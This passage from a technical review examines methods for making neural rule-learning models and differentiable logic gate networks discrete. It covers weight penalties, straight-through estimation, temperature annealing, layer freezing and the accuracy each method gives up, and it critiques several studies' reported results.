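Gradient descent on this penalty moves weights below 3 in absolute value towards 0 and larger ones towards 6 or -6. If the largest weight of an AND node is 6, then 3 also separates the conditions that can switch the node off alone from those that can't, so the penalty pulls every weight in the right direction as long as the node is not entangled. The penalty works less well for a node with weights 4 and 2.5. Both conditions are necessary because 2.5 is more than half of 4, but the penalty pushes the 4 up and the 2.5 down. Only the training error can stop it from deleting the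 second condition.

The entangled node with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6 has a penalty of 24, all of it from the three middle weights. If these shrink until their absolute values sum to less than 3, the node becomes "not a₁ and not a₅", the loose rule that a high cut-off would also have produced. If fitting the training examples requires the middle conditions, the error keeps the weights where they are. Three separate discrete nodes would have no penalty, but a penalty on single weights does not steer gradient descent towards that solution. This may be why Baugh and colleagues still found entangled nodes in models trained with a penalty on weights.

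A similar penalty can act on the outputs of AND nodes and on learned facts. A simple form is 1 − |y|, which is 0 when the output y is −1 or 1 and rises to 1 when y is 0. In the example of nested entanglement, the OR node relied on an AND node being only mildly false, at −0.523. Pushing that output to −1 during training removes that information while the OR node can still adjust. Training then has to reach a different solution, which it may fail to do.

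### A score that fell before any conversion

The gate selector δ, which makes each node behave as an AND or an OR, also puts pressure on the network during training. It lowered performance most on the space shuttle reports with 22 labels, where Baugh and colleagues tracked macro F1 over 300 passes through the training data. The score was near 0.45 while δ was small, not far below the ordinary network's 0.545, but it dropped when δ passed about 0.5 and never recovered. The finished model scored 0.094 on the test set, so it had lost about four fifths of its score before pruning began. Thresholding lowered the score of each shuttle model by at most 0.013.

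Each AND node in this model has 103 inputs. With equal weights, it would need 57 met conditions to be true at δ = 0.1 and 78 at δ = 0.5. A node therefore has to drop most of its inputs as δ rises, or it will almost never be true. All eight bird models did this and reached full strength with a perfect score. Baugh and colleagues suspect that the shuttle reports contain few general patterns. Perhaps a node that needs only some of many words predicts these labels better than any short list of required words, but a high δ rules out such a node.

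Stopping δ at 0.5 would preserve the network's accuracy, but the rules are only certain to match the network when δ reaches its full value.

### Computing with discrete weights

A stricter approach makes the network use discrete weights while it is still learning. This is difficult because rounding removes the gradient that gradient descent needs. For example, 0.2 and 0.21 both round to 0, so changing a weight from one to the other does not change the error.

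*Straight-through estimation* gets around this by keeping two versions of every weight. The network computes its answers with the discrete version, and training adjusts the continuous one. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, the discrete version is 1 if the continuous weight is above 1/3, −1 if it is below −1/3, and 0 otherwise. Training calculates how the error would respond to a small change in the discrete weight, then uses the result to adjust the continuous weight as if it had not been rounded.

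Suppose a continuous weight is 0.30, so the network uses 0, and the gradient indicates that a larger weight would reduce the error. One update raises the weight to 0.32, and the network still uses 0. The next raises it to 0.34, and the network now uses 1. Small updates thus accumulate until the discrete weight changes. After training, the program discards the continuous weights and keeps the discrete network, which was used to compute the error throughout training.

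The weakness is that a gradient describes a small change, while the weight can only jump from 0 to 1. The jump may overshoot and increase the error. Kusters, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features*, therefore reject the method and let a falling temperature T make the weights discrete:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−u/T))

Each weight is sigmoid(u/T), where training adjusts u and a lower temperature T pushes the weight closer to 0 or 1. If u is 0.5, the weight is 0.62 at T = 1, 0.99 at T = 0.1 and practically 1 at T = 0.01. The gradient is correct throughout, but it shrinks towards 0 as the weight approaches 0 or 1, so a weight can hardly switch between them late in training. At T = 0.0001, Kusters and colleagues found a negligible difference between the network and its rules.

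*Proximal regularisation*, the name that *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* gives to its second method, trains with continuous weights and adds penalties late. For the first 65% of training only the error counts. Then two terms enter gradually, and near the end the program multiplies them by ten:

λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σ w²(1 − w²)

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each term. The first term pulls every weight towards 0. The second is 0 at −1, 0 and 1, and between those values it peaks near −0.71 and 0.71. If the first term is too strong, it pulls useful weights to 0 before the second can hold them at 1 or −1. The network then gives the same output for every input.

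### Whole numbers without much learning

Łukasiewicz networks use truth values from 0 to 1. Each neuron adds its weighted inputs and its bias, then sets negative totals to 0 and totals above 1 to 1. A neuron with two inputs, each with weight 1, computes AND if its bias is −1 and OR if its bias is 0. Changing an input's weight to −1 and adding 1 to the bias negates that input.

Whole-number weights don't guarantee that a neuron is one of these gates. For example, a neuron with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes "at least two of the three" for true-or-false inputs, which no single AND or OR can reproduce. Entanglement can therefore remain even after a perfect conversion. In such cases, the extraction program tries to split the neuron into smaller ones and keeps the closest match.

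The study compared straight-through estimation and proximal regularisation with a third method, Levenberg–Marquardt. This is a training algorithm for small networks that takes larger and better-aimed steps than gradient descent. The networks trained with it also had shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. Every method ran ten times on each of six data sets. Straight-through estimation and proximal regularisation always ended with whole numbers, since both round by design. Levenberg–Marquardt often did not:

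| Data set | Levenberg–Marquardt: runs with whole numbers | Levenberg–Marquardt: accuracy | Straight-through: accuracy | Proximal: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 6 of 10 | 0.668 | 0.665 | 0.660 |
| Heart disease | 9 of 10 | 0.570 | 0.607 | 0.600 |
| MONK-1 | 7 of 10 | 0.565 | 0.600 | 0.558 |
| MONK-2 | 7 of 10 | 0.631 | 0.704 | 0.671 |
| MONK-3 | 10 of 10 | 0.714 | 0.632 | 0.472 |
| Breast cancer | 0 of 10 | 0.632 | 0.572 | 0.632 |

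A network can have only whole-number weights and still have learned almost nothing. On every data set except MONK-1, all ten proximal networks gave the same answer for every input, so on those data sets the last column shows what a model can score without learning anything. Straight-through estimation beat that score by 0.005 on the mushrooms and 0.007 on heart disease, and fell below it on breast cancer.

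The table doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by making the weights discrete, because the study did not test an unrestricted network on the same data. The one exception is breast cancer, where Levenberg–Marquardt training never produced whole-number weights and the reported accuracy is for the continuous network. That accuracy is 0.632, the same as always giving one answer, so training had apparently failed before any weights were rounded.

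A test with artificial data separates the two problems better. The networks had to learn complete truth tables for two known formulas. Weights of −1, 0 and 1 can express both formulas exactly, so any failure to recover them came from training. Levenberg–Marquardt recovered the first formula in one run out of ten and the second in five. Straight-through estimation always produced a discrete network, but its average F1 scores were only 0.27 and 0.545.

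The rounding function that the study applies during the last 15% of training may be part of the trouble. It is meant to move each weight gradually towards the nearest whole number. For a weight w between 0 and 1, the printed formula amounts to sinⁿ(πw/2), with n rising from 2 to 4, 8 and 16. Applied in turn to a weight of 0.7, these four steps give 0.79, 0.81, 0.69 and 0.14, so the weight ends up at 0 although 1 was nearer. If the program follows the printed formula, it deletes many weights that it should keep.

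### Two formulas from the same study

The best result is a formula for MONK-3, an artificial puzzle about robots with six attributes. One Levenberg–Marquardt run took six iterations to find

NOT (body shape OR jacket colour)

which was right for 97.2% of the test robots. The other nine runs averaged about 0.685, so the formula shows what the method can find, not what a user should expect from one run.

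The study attributes the remaining 2.8% error to wrong labels in the data, but the puzzle's published definition suggests another cause. A robot belongs to the class if its jacket is green and it holds a sword, or if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal. The printed formula doesn't name the values it refers to, but if they are "octagonal" and "blue", it is identical to the second condition. It would then miss only the octagonal robots with a green jacket and a sword, which are 12 of the 432 possible robots, or 2.8%.

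A formula for heart disease from a proximal run looks even more useful. It uses five of the 22 inputs and was right for 85.0% of the test patients, including 21 of the 24 who had the disease. But this run cannot be one of the ten proximal runs the study reports on this data, because all ten scored exactly 0.600. Without knowing how many extra runs it took to get this formula, we can't tell how reliable the method is.

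### Neurons that choose a logic gate

Logic gate networks, which Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, don't use weighted sums of conditions. Each neuron has two true-or-false inputs and must become one of the 16 possible logical functions of them, such as AND, OR or "the first but not the second". There are 16 because the inputs have four possible combinations, and a function can be true or false for each.

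During training, each neuron outputs a weighted average of the outputs of all 16 two-input logic gates. Truth values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so for inputs A and B, AND becomes A × B and OR becomes A + B − A × B. The neuron has one trainable number per gate, and softmax turns these numbers into the weights. After training, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

For example, a neuron might be 60% AND and 40% OR. If its inputs are 1 and 0, the AND gives 0, the OR gives 1 and the mixture gives 0.4. After conversion the neuron is a pure AND, so the next layer receives 0 instead of 0.4. An OR node in the semi-symbolic pipeline similarly loses the difference between a clear "false" and a near miss.

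The *discretisation gap* is the accuracy of the mixed network minus its accuracy after every neuron is reduced to a single gate. Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025), in *LILogic Net*, report a final gap below 0.1 percentage points for a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The gap was much larger early in training because each neuron was still a mix of several gates. It shrank as one gate came to make up nearly all of each neuron's mix.

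Fojcik and colleagues let the network learn its wiring in the same way, giving each input of a neuron a set of candidate connections, each with its own share. With 8,000 gates in a single layer, the converted network classified 98.45% of the test digits correctly, compared with 91.48% for the same number of gates with random, fixed wiring. A network of 32,000 gates reached 98.95%.

Discretisation barely lowers accuracy on this task, but the way these networks choose a class makes discretising them easier. The output gates are split into ten equal groups, one for each digit, and the network picks the digit whose group has the most gates outputting true. With 8,000 output gates, each digit has 800, so a few gates that change their output during conversion rarely change the prediction. Rules for bird species have no such margin, because a single wrong output can make the rules for two species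 true at once.

A small gap also doesn't mean the final accuracy is high. Fojcik and colleagues' largest network used 256,000 gates and reached 60.98% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The gap measures only the accuracy lost in the last step, not any accuracy the network never gained because it had to consist of gates.

### Fixing the first layers early

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, convert the network in stages during training. Their program tracks the uncertainty in the choice of gate for the first layer's neurons. When this uncertainty levels off, the program replaces each neuron in the layer with its most likely gate and stops training the layer, then repeats the process for the next layer. The later layers then receive only exact truth values and can adapt to them.

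Tests of this method on CIFAR-10 used networks with four layers that find local patterns in the image, followed by two general layers. The program fixed the first four layers during training and the last two at the end. Final accuracy, averaged over several runs, rose from 60.74% to 62.92% in a network with 145,000 neurons and from 65.27% to 66.87% in one with 291,000. These gains are larger than the variation between runs.

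Freezing layers mattered more than exactly when they were frozen. Freezing one layer every 10,000 training steps, without checking whether it had settled, gave 62.20% and 66.57%. Freezing more layers narrowed the gap, but freezing all of them during training did not give the best accuracy. Wang and colleagues think that early decisions limit what the network can still learn. Some of the accuracy loss moved from conversion to training, and the best compromise left a small gap.

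The same order could help a neural DNF model. Thresholding the AND layer first and then retraining the OR layer on exact truth values would remove nested entanglement, because the OR layer could no longer use values between true and false. The existing pipeline fine-tunes before thresholding, when those values are still available. Retraining would not repair the entangled AND nodes, and the new OR weights would still need converting.

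### Choosing gates by their effect on the task

Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that the gate with the largest share is not always the best choice for the network as a whole, even when every neuron is nearly certain. The proof uses neurons that choose between "always 0" and "always 1". Suppose there are 1,000 of them, the network adds up their outputs, and the ideal total is 10. If every neuron is 99% "always 0" and 1% "always 1", each outputs 0.01 and the total is exactly 10. Conversion picks "always 0" for every neuron, so the total drops to 0, even though setting ten neurons to "always 1" would give exactly 10. With more neurons, each can be even more certain while the error stays the same.

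Gerlach therefore tried to choose gates by their predicted effect on the error. For each candidate gate, the program multiplies two numbers and averages the result over the training examples:

- the gradient of the error with respect to the neuron's output
- the change in that output if the neuron switched to the gate

A negative average predicts that the switch will reduce the error. Training already computes the gradient, so the score takes little extra computation.

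Picking the gate with the best score proved unreliable. In the four pattern-finding layers of a network like that of Wang and colleagues, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of switching to that gate was between −0.63 and −0.24, so the switches predicted to help most tended to do the most harm. For the gate with the largest share, the correlation was between 0.74 and 0.99. This is because a gradient predicts the effect well only near the current output. The best-scoring gates typically produced outputs far from it, while the gate with the largest share usually gave almost the same output as the mixture.

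So Gerlach kept the likeliest gate and used the score only to decide when to fix it. A neuron becomes a single gate once its smoothed score has been negative at three checks in a row. The neurons in this network also try out new combinations of gates and inputs as they learn, and this search can either continue or stop when freezing begins. These are the average accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| When the gates become fixed | Search continues | Search stops |
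|---|---|---|
| only after training | 64.63% | 64.63% |
| layer by layer | 64.10% | 65.99% |
| one by one, when the score allows it | 66.25% | 65.93% |
| all at once, two thirds of the way through | 66.41% | 66.12% |

Layer-by-layer freezing reproduced the earlier gain only when the search stopped, which is how Wang and colleagues had used it. Fixing the gates one by one did no better than fixing them all at once. Some part of the network, probably the last two layers, must have kept learning after that, because otherwise nothing could have improved. The gain seems to come mainly from training on discrete values for a while, however the network reaches them. It is modest, at most 1.8 percentage points in this table.

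### A circuit is not a rule list

Gradient descent can train a logic gate network that becomes fully discrete with almost no loss of accuracy at the final step, but the resulting circuit is hard to express as readable rules. In the 8,000-gate digit network, each gate reads two of 784 pixels, so a single gate is easy to understand, for example "this pixel is bright and that one is dark". The network classifies an image as a 7 when more of the 800 gates for 7 are true than in any other digit's group, and writing that vote as an OR of ANDs would take an astronomical number of rules. The CIFAR-10 network with 291,000 neurons still needs about 163,000 logical operations after a program has removed the redundant ones.

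The way a gate network chooses between options can be applied to rules as well. Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026), in *ANDRE*, give each possible condition of a rule three options: use the fact, use its negation, or leave it out. These correspond to the weights 6, −6 and 0. Softmax again assigns shares, and the value of the condition is

1 − (1 − p₁b)(1 − p₂(1 − b))(1 − p₃)

where b is the truth value of the fact, from 0 to 1, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of the three options. With shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a true fact gives 0.82 and a false one 0.19. When the first share reaches 1, the condition is simply the fact itself. An extra loss term pushes the shares towards such clear choices. Every choice is then part of a rule, so the result stays readable if there are few rules and most conditions drop out.

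Kusters and colleagues show that a short rule list can come close to an ordinary network. Their model, R2N, has an AND layer and an OR layer whose weights the falling temperature drives to 0 or 1. A layer in front of them learns the facts, each of which is an inequality such as 0.2x₁ + 0.5x₃ > 0.5. These are the results on four public data sets with yes-or-no answers:

| Data set | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy of R2N | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
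|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 6 | 3.3 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Heloc | 3 | 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Adult | 2 | 3.5 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| House | 5 | 2.2 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The figures for the ordinary networks come from an earlier paper, so small differences mean little. That paper's rule learner, DR-Net, which uses straight-through estimation, was no more accurate than R2N on any of the four data sets and needed more rules on three. These results don't show which training method is better, because each DR-Net condition can only compare one feature with a fixed value, while an R2N condition can combine several. Combining features also makes the R2N lists shorter than they would be with single-feature conditions, but the reader has to interpret a weighted sum in each condition.
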